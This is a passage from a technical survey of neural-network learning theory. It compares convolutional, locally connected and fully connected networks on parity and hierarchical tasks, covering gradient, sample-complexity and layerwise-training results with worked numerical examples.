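where $N = 2^k$ is the number of possible patterns. The first term pays for the movement of the filters, the second for the distance from zero to the perfect output weights, and the third for the size of the individual steps. The bound holds for every distribution of input bits. Since the hinge loss is at least 1 on any misclassified input, a loss of 0.1 means an error rate of at most 10%.

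Setting $k = \log_2 n$ makes $N$ equal to $n$. The second term is then below $\varepsilon$ when the width $q$ is of order $n^3(\log n)^4/\varepsilon^2$, and the third is below $\varepsilon$ when the number of steps $T$ is of order $n^3(\log n)^2/\varepsilon^2$. The paper's corollary has $(\log n)^2$ in the width and $\log n$ in the number of steps. Those powers are too small because they leave a second term of order $\varepsilon\log n$, but both quantities are still polynomial after the correction.

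The polynomial is very large, however. For $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$, $c = 1$ and an average loss of 0.1, the bound requires about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ filters and $8 \times 10^{13}$ steps. At that width, the filters move by less than a billionth of their initial length. The theorem therefore describes a network that in effect learns only its output weights, which is enough because the patches are small. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that the initial weights are non-standard and expect a similar result for Gaussian ones.

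### Why a fully connected network misses the pattern

In the negative result, the input bits are uniformly random and the target is the parity of the first $k$ bits. Each hidden neuron's initial weights come from a distribution that stays the same when the inputs are reordered, as it does when the weights are drawn independently from one common distribution.

Shuffling the input positions in the same way for every example does not change a fully connected network's average performance, because its initial weights were equally likely to come in any order. The network therefore gains nothing from the relevant bits being next to each other. Learning the parity of bits 1 to 10 is as hard for it as learning the parity of ten bits scattered over the input, and a 1,000-bit input contains about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ different sets of ten.

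This count limits the gradient. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz assume that the initial outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, where the hinge loss is linear. The gradient for the output weight $u_i$ is then

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\sigma(w^{(i)}\cdot x + b_i)\big],$$

which is, up to its sign, the correlation between the target and the neuron's output. On uniformly random bits the parities of different sets are uncorrelated. Parseval's identity says that the squares of a function's correlations with all $2^n$ parities add up to the function's mean square, which for this neuron is at most $c^2$. The average over the $\binom nk$ parities of $k$ bits is therefore at most $c^2/\binom nk$. By the symmetry of the initial weights, this average also bounds the expected squared gradient for the actual target.

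With $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $c = 1$, the typical gradient is at most $2\times10^{-12}$. Estimating it from $m$ examples gives a random error of up to about $1/\sqrt m$. Reducing that error to the size of the gradient would take about $2.6\times10^{23}$ examples, which is the number of ways to choose ten of the 1,000 bits.

The convolutional network has a much larger gradient on the same task. At the position where the patch contains all of the parity's bits, a neuron outputs $\tfrac1{10}$ on one patch in 1,024, so the gradient for its output weight has size $1/10{,}240$, or about $10^{-4}$. At every other position the gradient is exactly zero, because the patch lacks at least one of those bits. A single step on the population loss therefore gives the output weights at the right position the correct signs. If the filters cover all 1,024 patterns, the network then classifies every input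 correctly.

The hidden layer of the fully connected network takes a little more care. The gradient for the weight on bit $j$ contains an extra factor $x_j$, so the argument can only use permutations that leave bit $j$ where it is. These reach $\binom{n-1}{k}$ sets if bit $j$ is outside the parity and $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ sets if it is inside, and the expected squared gradient is at most the inverse of the relevant number. The theorem as printed applies the smaller of the two inverses to every weight, but its proof supports only the larger. For the example above, this raises the bound on the whole layer from $3.8\times10^{-21}q$ to $3.8\times10^{-19}q$. Adding up the correct bound for each weight separately gives

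$$\frac{2qn}{\binom nk} \approx 7.6\times10^{-21}\,q,$$

which is only twice the printed value. Even with a million hidden neurons, the expected squared length of the hidden layer's gradient is below $10^{-14}$.

When $k = \log_2 n$, the binomial coefficient $\binom nk$ grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. A network of polynomial size therefore starts with a negligible gradient, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that gradient descent gets stuck at initialization.

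The paper also considers whether a program could search for a suitable architecture before training. If the order of the bits is unknown, the task becomes learning a function of $k$ arbitrary bits, a well-studied problem. The best algorithm it cites takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$ when $k$ is of order $\log n$. A convolutional network avoids this search because its designer has specified which inputs are neighbours.

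### The experiments with rows of digits

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested the prediction on rows of $n$ handwritten MNIST digits, each scaled and cropped to 24 by 8 pixels. The label was the parity of the three digits in the middle. They trained a fully connected, a convolutional and a locally connected network, each with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, for 30 passes through the data. Each filter in the convolutional and locally connected networks covered three neighbouring digits.

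The convolutional and locally connected networks both did well at every row length. The fully connected network got much worse as the row grew, and at 19 digits it did no better than chance. The locally connected network clearly outperformed the convolutional one, which the theory does not explain.

These results are weaker evidence for a superpolynomial gap than they may seem. A row of 19 digits has only 969 sets of three. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, cite a proof that a fully connected network can learn a parity of any fixed number $k$ of bits from roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples, which is polynomial in $n$. The experiment shows that the fully connected network fell behind within a fixed training budget, but it does not test what happens when the pattern also gets longer.

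A second experiment used the parity of the first, middle and last digits. In short rows the ranking reversed, and the fully connected network did much better than the other two. A local network with one hidden layer adds up functions of single patches. If odd and even digits are equally common, no such sum correlates with the parity of three digits that never share a patch. In long rows all three networks did poorly.

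### Beyond the first gradient

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training fails, because the weights might move to a region where the gradient is larger. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024), Lahoti, Karp and colleagues object that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz give no lower bound for fully connected networks and rely on the gradient being too small for a machine with finite precision.

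*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) answers much of this objection by bounding the whole training run. The argument starts from the same symmetry. If shuffling the inputs only shuffles the trained network, then a method that learns the parity of the first ten bits also learns the parity of any other ten. No single direction in weight space helps with more than a tiny fraction of these parities.

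Their theorem concerns noisy gradient descent on the squared loss, which adds Gaussian noise of size $\tau$ to every step and clips the network's gradient to a maximum length $R$. On a parity, a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, the probability of having improved on this by at least $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big[L(w_T) \le 1-\varepsilon\big] \;\le\; \frac{\eta R}{2\tau}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\binom nk}} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon\binom nk}.$$

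For a parity of ten bits out of 1,000, with $\eta R$ a thousand times the noise, the chance that the loss has fallen even to 0.99 after a trillion steps is about 0.1%.

The bound holds for networks of any depth, provided that the first layer is fully connected, its initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution, and no connection bypasses it. Abbe and Boix-Adserà point out that the proof relies on the added noise, which can hinder training, and on an input distribution that shuffling leaves unchanged, which is rare in real data.

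They also determine which functions of uniformly random bits a fully connected network can learn weakly in this way, meaning that it beats the zero function by a polynomially small margin. With symmetric initial weights, these are the functions that correlate noticeably with the parity of a bounded number of bits, or of all but a bounded number. Two layers are enough to learn these functions weakly, and adding more layers does not enlarge the class.

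Many $k$-patterns are therefore not hard in this sense. The majority of eleven consecutive bits has a correlation of about 0.25 with each of those bits. A randomly filled table $g$ typically has a correlation of around $2^{-k/2}$ with each bit, which is $1/\sqrt n$ when $k = \log_2 n$. A fully connected network can therefore gain some advantage on most patterns, but it may not learn them completely. The separation depends on parities and other patterns with no such simple component.

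The symmetry argument also does not cover the parity of all $n$ bits, since there is only one such set and shuffling does not change it. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that this parity is also hard to learn for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and Gaussian initial weights. They again study gradient descent with added noise, but their loss is the negative of the correlation between output and target. Their key step is a proof that a threshold neuron with Gaussian weights has an average squared correlation below $6e^{-k/4}$ with any fixed parity of $k \ge 2$ bits. The gradients are therefore exponentially small in $k$ almost everywhere, so training is little more than a random walk.

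That argument is useful only for long parities. At $k = 10$, the bound on the squared correlation is 0.49. With noise and initial weights of unit variance, 1,000 neurons and 1,000 steps, the full theorem applies only to parities of more than 1,600 bits. It never covers patterns of length $\log_2 n$, so the bound of Abbe and Boix-Adserà is still the relevant one for those.

Learning the full parity depends heavily on the initial weights. Abbe and colleagues start every hidden weight at $+1$ or $-1$. Each neuron's weighted sum then gives the number of input bits that disagree with its weights, and the parity of that number equals the parity of the input up to a fixed sign. With order $n^4$ ReLU neurons, or $n^2$ if the ReLU is clipped, one step of gradient descent on the output weights classifies every input correctly. This still holds with Gaussian noise of order $1/n$ in the hidden weights.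 With fully Gaussian weights, noisy gradient descent on the same kind of network does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's filters also have entries of equal size and random sign, and a ten-bit parity is the full parity of the patch that contains it. A fully connected network cannot exploit this match when the ten bits lie among 1,000. Abbe and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that when both $k$ and $n-k$ grow with $n$, gradient descent with large batches and limited precision fails to learn parities of $k$ out of $n$ bits from any initialization that is symmetric under reordering the inputs. Setting each neuron's weights to zero outside one patch of neighbouring inputs would break the symmetry but also build the local structure into the network by hand.

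### When shared weights matter

None of this depends on weight sharing. The proof that random filters cover all patterns works separately at each position, so the guarantee also holds for a locally connected network, as Malach and Shalev-Shwartz point out. The relevant patch is always in the same place, and filters learned at other positions would not help there.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Weight Sharing is Crucial to Successful Optimization*, construct a task where sharing is decisive because several positions need the same filter, but only one of them makes it easy to find. The input consists of $p$ patches $z_1,\dots,z_p$, each with $k$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The target is

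$$s(u\cdot z_1) + \prod_{l=1}^{p} s(u\cdot z_l),$$

where $s$ is a smooth version of the sign function and $u$ is an unknown filter. The student has the same form, with either one filter for all patches or a separate filter $w_l$ for each. (The paper calls the version with separate filters fully connected, but each filter sees only one patch, so it is locally connected in the usual sense.)

The product is hard to learn because its gradient, which moves $w_l$ towards $u$, is multiplied by the correlations between student and teacher on all the other patches. A random filter is nearly orthogonal to $u$, with a cosine of about $1/\sqrt k$, so a product of several such correlations is tiny. The single term $s(u \cdot z_1)$ has no such factor and moves $w_1$ towards $u$ quickly, but it does not affect the other filters. With high probability, the locally connected student still has a loss of at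 least $\tfrac18$ after any number of steps that grows more slowly than $k^{p/4}$.

If the filter is shared, the single term turns it towards $u$ for every patch at once. All the correlations in the product rise together, and the product then also turns the filter towards $u$. Gradient descent comes within $\varepsilon$ of $u$ in a number of steps polynomial in $p$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the starting filter makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with $u$, which happens half the time.

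In a simpler version in the paper, a linear term replaces $s(u\cdot z_1)$ and the cosine of $\sum_l u\cdot z_l$ replaces the product. Sharing then makes the loss strictly bowl-shaped, with curvatures that differ by a factor of at most 5. Without sharing, gradient descent has to cross a region where the gradient is exponentially small in $p\|u\|^2$.

Experiments used five patches of 75 Gaussian numbers each and 3,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent. Both students learned the single term alone, and neither learned the product alone. Only the student with a shared filter learned their sum. Results were broadly the same with patches of MNIST images, and when the student also had to learn how to combine the five filter outputs. At this size $k^{p/4}$ is only about 220, so the observed failure is stronger than the theorem guarantees. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the gap is computational,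 since the numbers of samples the two students need differ only by a factor of $p$ and the training sets were large enough for both.

### How many examples each network needs

A fully connected network can also do worse than a convolutional one because it needs more data, however long it trains. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) prove this in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* using a stronger symmetry. If a fully connected network starts from independent Gaussian weights and is trained with stochastic gradient descent, applying the same rotation to every training and test input leaves its predictions unchanged on average.

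A simple example shows how this symmetry limits learning. Each input has a single non-zero entry, $+1$ or $-1$, in one of $n$ places, and its label is the sign of that entry. Because of the symmetry, a fully connected network's prediction can depend on a new input only through its inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than $n/2$ training examples, at least half of the new inputs have an inner product of zero with all of them. The network can only guess the labels of those inputs, so its overall error rate is at least ¼.

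In the main theorem, the inputs are $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the label says whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. A fully connected network that learns this target also has to be able to learn its rotated versions, which include a family with about $n^2/8$ degrees of freedom. Each label gives at most one bit of information, so the network needs on the order of $n^2$ examples at any depth and width. A convolutional network that squares its inputs and pools over each half reduces every example to two numbers. The number of examples it needs does not depend on $n$, and gradient descent on its output weights is enough to train it.

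AdaGrad and the similar method Adam do not have the rotation symmetry, but they keep the symmetry under reordering. For these methods, Li and colleagues use images made of a row of $n$ pixels, all black except for two white ones, which are either adjacent or separated by one black pixel. The task is to tell the two patterns apart. Any method with the reordering symmetry needs at least $n/10$ examples to get the error rate down to ¼. A convolutional network that fits nine training examples perfectly has a 99% probability of making no errors on new images, because one example of each pattern is enough. Li and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds such a fit.

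The task in the experiments was to compare the total squared brightness of two colour channels in a 32-by-32 image. Convolutional networks consistently generalized better than fully connected ones trained on the same number of examples, on both Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10 photographs.

Lahoti and colleagues argue that these tasks do not resemble vision, where an object can appear anywhere in the image. In their own task, the input has $p$ patches of $k$ numbers each. One patch, chosen at random for each example, contains an unknown signal or its negative, and Gaussian noise of variance $v$ is added to the whole input. The label is the sign of the signal. The table gives the number of examples each kind of network needs, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

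| Task | Source | Fully connected | Locally connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which half has the larger sum of squares | Li and colleagues | At least $n^2$ | – | Independent of $n$ |
| Adjacent or separated pixels | Li and colleagues | At least $n$ | – | Independent of $n$ |
| Moving signal | Lahoti and colleagues | At least $v\,p^2k$ | Between $v\,pk$ and $v\,p(p+k)$ | At most $v\,(p+k)$ |

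For 100 patches of 100 numbers and $v = 1$, these expressions come to a million examples for the fully connected network, 10,000 to 20,000 for the locally connected one and 200 for the convolutional one. (One theorem in the paper prints $p^2k$ as the lower bound for locally connected networks, but its proof gives $pk$.)

The factors of $p$ have separate causes. For a network with the rotation symmetry, the signal in each of its $p$ positions is a different direction in a space of $pk$ dimensions. Learning one direction takes about $v\,pk$ examples with the signal in that position, and only one example in $p$ has it there, so the total is about $v\,p^2k$. A locally connected network has the patch locations built into its architecture and has only $k$ numbers to learn for each patch, but it still has to learn the signal $p$ times from separate examples. A convolutional network learns the signal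 once from all the examples.

The upper bounds come from two steps of gradient descent, each followed by rescaling any filter longer than 1. The activation outputs zero for any input within an adjustable distance of zero. The first step turns the filter roughly towards the signal, enough for the activation to suppress most of the pure-noise patches in the second step. Lahoti and colleagues use $p$ hidden neurons and contrast this with the $2^k$ that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz need. The comparison is uneven because a single unknown signal is a much simpler target than an arbitrary table with $2^k$ entries.

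More recent work also separates the effects of locality and weight sharing. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) finds that a regularizing effect of stable gradient descent requires small receptive fields, but not shared weights or pooling. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) describe exactly how convolutional and locally connected students learn from a convolutional teacher in the limit of a large feature dimension $D$. A student whose filters are the same size as the teacher's needs on the order of $D$ examples, and one with larger filters needs on the order of $D\log D$.

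If the $p$ positions are uncorrelated, the convolutional and locally connected students follow the same path, and the convolutional one is exactly $p$ times faster. When positions are correlated, this advantage can shrink, and the locally connected student ends up with the lower error at the same step size. If the step size is instead tuned to the length of training, the locally connected student does better in short runs and the convolutional one does better in long runs.

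## Deep networks on hierarchical data

Every training guarantee so far is for a network with one hidden layer. One hidden layer is enough for local patterns, because the label depends on a single short patch. The label of a photograph usually depends on the whole image through a hierarchy of parts, such as edges that form shapes and shapes that form objects. A deep network could detect the smallest parts in its first layer and combine them in later ones. But the training data normally contain only the input and the final label, so a proof has to show how training leads the first layer to detect the parts that matter.

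### The Random Hierarchy Model

Theorists study this question with artificial data generated from the label by a branching process. *Deep Learning and Hierarchal Generative Models* (Mossel, 2016) used ideas from the theory of evolutionary trees to prove that a class of deep algorithms can label such data efficiently while a class of shallow ones cannot. These algorithms were not neural networks trained by gradient descent. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a version suited to networks.

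In this model the label is a symbol. A rule replaces it with a string of $s$ symbols, further rules replace each of those with $s$ symbols, and so on for $L$ levels. The final string is the input, and its length is $d = s^L$. Every symbol has $m$ rules, and the generator picks one at random each time. The rules are random but stay the same for all examples, and the learner does not know them. No two symbols can turn into the same string, so every string of $s$ symbols has at most one parent. Synonyms are strings with the same parent.

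With $s = 2$, $L = 3$, $m = 4$ and four symbols A, B, C and D at every level, there are 16 pairs of symbols, and each symbol has four of them as its rules. For example, A might turn into AB, BD, CC or DA, which makes these four pairs synonyms. The label turns into two symbols, then four, then eight. The generator makes seven replacements with four choices each, so every label has $4^7 = 16{,}384$ possible inputs. The four labels together account for all 65,536 strings of eight symbols.

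Changing one input symbol can change the label, so similar training examples don't reliably predict the label of a new input. But if the synonyms were known, a learner could replace each pair of symbols with its parent, shortening the input from eight symbols to four, then two, then one. Each step needs only a table with 16 entries.

Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that deep networks can exploit this shortcut and shallow ones cannot. In the version used in later work, a deep network needs about $m^L$ examples and a shallow one about $m^{s^L}$, ignoring smaller factors. These numbers are 64 and 65,536 in the three-level example, and 1,024 and about $1.8\times10^{19}$ with five levels. For $m = 4$ and $s = 2$, $m^L$ is the square of the input length.

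### How the label reveals synonyms

Synonyms have the same parent, so they give the same information about the label. If AB and BD are synonyms and 40% of the inputs that start with AB have label C, then 40% of the inputs that start with BD also have label C. Pairs with different parents usually have different percentages, because the random rules distribute parents unevenly across labels. A learner can therefore find synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each label.

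Cagnetta and colleagues estimate how many examples this takes by comparing the unevenness with the sampling error. In the example, a given label can produce the first pair of the input through $4^3 = 64$ sequences of rules. These lead to 16 different pairs, so each pair comes up four times on average, with a typical deviation of about two, or half the average. A sample of $P$ examples contains each combination of a label and a pair about $P/64$ times, with a relative error of $1/\sqrt{P/64}$. This error is also one half when $P = 256$, which is the number of labels times $m^L$. The same calculation gives this formula for other values of $m$ and $L$ if the sequences of rules behave as though independent.

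Cagnetta and colleagues tested the estimate by training convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers, using stochastic gradient descent on all layers together. The number of examples needed to reduce the error to a tenth of that of random guessing closely followed the formula. Deep fully connected networks gave similar results, so on this task depth matters more than the convolutional design. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer, tested with $s = L = 2$, needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs just to reduce their error to 70% of that of random guessing.

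Depth does not help if small patches of the input are uncorrelated with the label. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that every patch was equally common under every label, the accuracy of deep convolutional networks stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. With two labels, two symbols and two rules per symbol, this version of the model is the parity problem.

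### Training one layer at a time

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) turn the counting argument into a learning guarantee in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. Their convolutional network has $L$ layers and non-overlapping patches of length $s$, so its connections match the tree. They train one layer at a time, starting with the layer next to the input, and freeze each layer before training the next on fresh examples.

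A layer first computes a large number of random features of each patch, which are sines and cosines of random weighted sums. These stay fixed. A trainable matrix $W$ then turns the features $x$ into one number per label. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\hat{\mathbb E}\,\big\|e_{\text{label}} - Wx\big\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb E}$ is the average over the examples, and $e_{\text{label}}$ has a 1 in the position of the correct label and 0 elsewhere. This is ridge regression, a convex problem that gradient descent solves easily. Only the first patch of each example enters the loss. The network then uses the same $W$ on all the other patches, because the rules are the same at every position.

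The best prediction from a patch is the vector of label probabilities for inputs that start with that patch. The trained layer's output, rescaled so that its entries sum to 1, is close to this vector. Synonyms therefore get nearly the same output. In the example, the outputs for the 16 input pairs form four clusters, one for each possible parent. These clusters serve the same purpose as the parents' names, which the network does not recover and which the labels alone do not determine in general.

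The next layer receives pairs of these outputs, and its random features keep different pairs apart. If $h$ and $h'$ are the inputs to the features for two patches, the inner product of the feature vectors is approximately

$$\exp\!\big(-\|h-h'\|^2/2\sigma^2\big),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the random sums. Ren and colleagues choose $\sigma$ to be larger than the width of a cluster but smaller than the distance between clusters. Two versions of the same patch then have nearly identical features, while different patches have nearly orthogonal ones. The second layer again faces 16 distinct patches, and the same regression groups them by parent. The top layer has a single patch, which determines the label.

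In an earlier paper, *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018) trained convolutional networks layer by layer on a similar tree model of images, with a clustering step after the gradient updates for each layer. On CIFAR images, the algorithm was about as accurate as ordinary training. Random features, a more standard network component, make the separate clustering step unnecessary.

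Small errors do not grow from layer to layer, partly because the position of an output within its cluster depends only on replacements further down the tree. Given the patch, this position carries no information about the label, so the next layer cannot learn anything misleading from it. The accuracy a layer needs also depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the layer above, because the overlap between the features of different patches falls exponentially as $\sigma$ shrinks.

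### Assumptions and cost

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The branching number $s$ is known, so the network's patches can match the tree.
- Every level has $V$ symbols with $m$ rules each, and every patch has at most one possible parent.
- No possible patch is too rare. Each occurs in the first position with a probability of at least $1/\kappa$ times what it would be if all patches were equally likely.
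- At level $l$, counted downwards from the label, patches with different parents have label probabilities that differ by at least $c\,m^{-l/2}$.

The signal in the last assumption gets weaker further from the label. For $m = 4$ and $c = 1$, it is ½ at the top level, ¼ at the next and ⅛ at the input. Detecting a difference takes a number of examples proportional to its inverse square, so the three layers need 4, 16 and 64 examples, multiplied by a common factor. Most of the data go into training the layer next to the input. The total is at most of order

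$$\kappa V^2m^2sL\,\log^2(Vm\kappa/\delta)\;c^{-2}\,m^L,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The width and the number of gradient steps are polynomial in the same quantities and $m^L$.

The bound is informative only for large problems. In the example, $V^2m^2sL$ is 1,536, and multiplying this by 64 already gives more than the number of possible inputs. For random rules, Ren and colleagues prove the signal assumption only when $V$ and $m$ grow in proportion to $\log d$ and each symbol is equally common in the first position. They guarantee a signal of $(20m)^{-(l-1)/2}$ in this case, so the sample bound contains $(20m)^{L-1}$ instead of $m^{L-1}$. At $m = 20$ this doubles the exponent of $m$. The effect shrinks as $m$ grows, and they write the result as $m^{(1+o(1))L}$, where $o(1)$ tends to zero as inputs get longer.

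### The unproved half of the conjecture

Ren and colleagues prove that deep networks can learn the model with about $m^L$ examples. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more still rests on heuristic arguments and the experiments with four-symbol inputs.

The number $m^{s^L}$ is also too high when $s$ is greater than 2. Each label has $m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$ possible inputs, so for $s = 3$ and $L = 2$ the exponent is 4 rather than 9. A learner can memorize the inputs once it has seen almost all of them, so no method should need many more examples than there are inputs. The corrected number is still exponential in $d$ for fixed $s$.

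Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove both halves for a different target. For eight uniformly random bits, one such target is

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big[\tfrac12(x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8) + x_1x_2\cdots x_8\Big].$$

The pairs, the groups of four and the full product each contribute a third of the variance. Longer inputs have more levels, and the learner is not given the grouping of the bits.

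The learner builds long products out of short ones. Its first layer tests all products of up to two bits and keeps those that correlate with the target. The next layer tests products of up to two factors, where each factor is a bit or a product already kept. For 1,024 bits, this means about two million candidates per layer, compared with $2^{1024}$ possible products. Training adjusts one weight at a time, which also removes duplicates. Once one copy of a product has accounted for its part of the target, a second copy has nothing left to fit, so its weight stays at zero.

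A network of constant depth and polynomial width cannot represent these targets accurately if its activations are smooth and its weight matrices are not too large. Such a network is close to a low-degree polynomial, while at least a third of the target's variance lies in products of $\sqrt d$ or more bits. The root-mean-square error is therefore at least ¼ for large $d$, however the network is trained. The smoothness condition covers activations such as the sigmoid but excludes the ReLU. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) proves exponential gaps between successive depths in what ReLU networks can approximate, but not in what they learn through training.

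### Labels built from simpler labels

The trees in the Random Hierarchy Model are shallow compared with the input length, since $L$ grows at most like $\log d$. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proves a learning guarantee for hierarchies of polynomial depth. The guarantee holds for any input distribution, but the training data must contain much more information.

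Each example comes with $n$ yes-or-no labels. The simplest are elementary functions of the input, and all others are elementary functions of simpler labels. A function is elementary if it is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $K$ whose value keeps a minimum distance from zero. Any yes-or-no function of $K$ bits qualifies. An image might have labels for curved lines and dark regions, then for wheels and windows, and finally for cars. The algorithm receives all the labels for every training example, but no information about which labels depend on which.

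The network is a residual network, in which each layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it:

$$x \mapsto x + W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b).$$

The weights $W_1$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed, while $W_2$ starts at zero. An untrained layer therefore passes its input through unchanged. Training adjusts $W_2$ one layer at a time, and each stage is again a convex problem. The first layer learns the simplest labels, and later layers can use its predictions to learn the next ones.

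Correct signs alone are not enough to learn the next level. A prediction of 0.1 has the right sign for a label of $+1$, but a polynomial designed for inputs of $\pm1$ may give a wrong result at 0.1. Daniely shows that further layers push correct predictions towards $\pm1$. The proof compares a trained layer with one based on the function $1.5z - 0.5z^3$, which takes 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87 and then 0.98 when applied repeatedly. After enough of these refinements, the network can learn the next level.

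The theorem guarantees only a little progress per layer, so its network is very deep. If every label depends on two simpler ones and there are a million examples, the theorem requires about 2,200 layers per level of the hierarchy. For 1,000 labels, the width bound is about $6\times10^{30}$ neurons per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms. Daniely notes that these bounds are probably far from optimal.

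The theorem extends to polynomial depth because a hierarchy of labels can follow the steps of any polynomial-size circuit. If the output of every gate is supplied as a label, each label is a simple function of earlier ones. This holds even for circuits that compute cryptographic functions, which are probably impossible to learn efficiently from their final outputs alone.

A human labeller cannot supply every gate's output, because that would mean revealing the whole computation. Daniely's "brain dump" construction models a labeller who reveals less. The labeller's brain is a circuit with $d$ neurons per layer, each depending on a few neurons in the layer before. The labeller supplies majority votes over small random groups of neurons, with some of the neurons' signs reversed. Each vote correlates with every neuron in its group, so with enough votes, the labels together reveal each neuron's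 value and form a hierarchy that the network can learn.

Slightly more than $g^2 d\log N$ votes per layer are enough for groups of $g$ neurons and $N$ possible inputs. With 1,000 neurons per layer, groups of three and all $2^{1000}$ inputs allowed, this is more than six million votes. The labeller no longer reports neurons directly, but has to answer thousands of times as many questions as there are neurons.

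Parity illustrates the importance of supervision. Suppose the target is the product of 1,024 bits. Daniely's network can learn it in ten levels if each example is also labelled with the products of 512 pairs of bits, 256 groups of four, and so on, for 1,023 labels in total. With only the final product as a label, layerwise training of the kind Ren and Dandi analyse has no signal to learn from, because no smaller group of bits correlates with that product. Their theorem requires only one label per example, but that label must correlate with small parts of the input.

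Daniely argues that the internet supplies so many labels, from simple to complex, that they probably form usable hierarchies. The theorem does not establish this, and Daniely leaves testing it on real data to future work. Real training examples usually come with one label instead of all that apply. Hierarchical models can still be learned efficiently in that case, but it is not known whether gradient methods on neural networks can learn them.

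### From layerwise to joint training

In ordinary training, gradient descent updates all layers together, and the lower layers receive information about the label only through the layers above. Layerwise training avoids this interaction by giving each layer direct access to the label, then freezing the layer's weights once it is trained.

For the Random Hierarchy Model, the difference between end-to-end and layerwise training seems to be small. The networks that Cagnetta and colleagues trained end to end needed about as many examples as the layerwise theorem predicts. They also developed the same kind of internal representation, with each layer beyond the first becoming insensitive to exchanges of synonyms one level further up. This happened at all levels at about the same training set size. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) cites another result in which a method that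 passes no gradients between layers learned the model from a similar number of examples.

However, end-to-end training alone is not sufficient. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained deep networks in the "lazy" regime, where the weights move too little for the hidden layers to learn new features. These networks needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the tree. The layerwise theorem also uses fixed random features, but each layer computes them from the trained output of the layer below, where synonyms are already close together.

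Layerwise training can fail on other targets. A lower layer trained alone is fitted to the whole label, including parts that depend on features only higher layers can compute. This may distort its features, and freezing the layer makes the distortion permanent. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, proved that training the layers jointly can correct the distortion. Once the higher layers fit their part of the target, the remaining error gives the lower layers a cleaner signal, and their features improve. They also proved that kernel methods, which learn only a linear function of fixed features, need superpolynomial resources on such targets. Their theorem covers very deep networks, but Ren and colleagues describe the training algorithm as highly specialized.

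*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) replaces gradient descent with a sequence of spectral estimators, one for each layer. In *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, Bruna (2026) instead trains all layers simultaneously by stochastic gradient descent, with a new example at each step.

Bruna's target resembles a deeper version of the one-filter network of Brutzkus and Globerson. The inputs are Gaussian, and each of the $L$ layers applies one unknown filter of length $k$ to non-overlapping patches, followed by an activation. The network therefore has only $kL$ weights for an input of $k^L$ numbers. Joint training from a favourable start recovers the filters almost exactly with about $k^{L-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. A random start is favourable with a probability that does not shrink as $k$ grows.

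| Target | Source | Supervision | Training | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Hierarchy Model | Ren and colleagues | One label | Layer by layer | About $m^L$ |
| Sums of nested products | Ren and colleagues | One number | Layer by layer, one weight at a time | Polynomial in $d$ |
| Hierarchy of labels | Daniely | All labels at every level | Layer by layer | Polynomial in $n$ and $d$ for fixed $K$ |
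| One filter per layer, Gaussian inputs | Bruna | One number | All layers together | About $k^{L-1}$ |

Joint gradient training needs about a million examples to learn Bruna's target with four layers and filters of length 100, while a spectral method needs about 10,000, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The gradient guarantee also requires a smooth activation with a non-zero average slope and filters whose weight is spread over many entries. The number of layers must stay fixed as the filters get longer, so the theorem does not cover hierarchies whose depth grows with the input. Training maximizes the correlation between the student's and the teacher's outputs, with every filter held at norm 1, instead of minimizing the usual squared error.

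## Very wide fully connected networks on well-separated data

The theorems on hierarchical data restrict the target. A wide enough fully connected network needs no such restriction to reach low training loss. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent fits any labels if no two training inputs are parallel. Their network has one hidden layer of $q$ ReLU neurons:

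$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt q}\sum_{r=1}^{q} a_r \max(0,\, w_r\cdot x).$$

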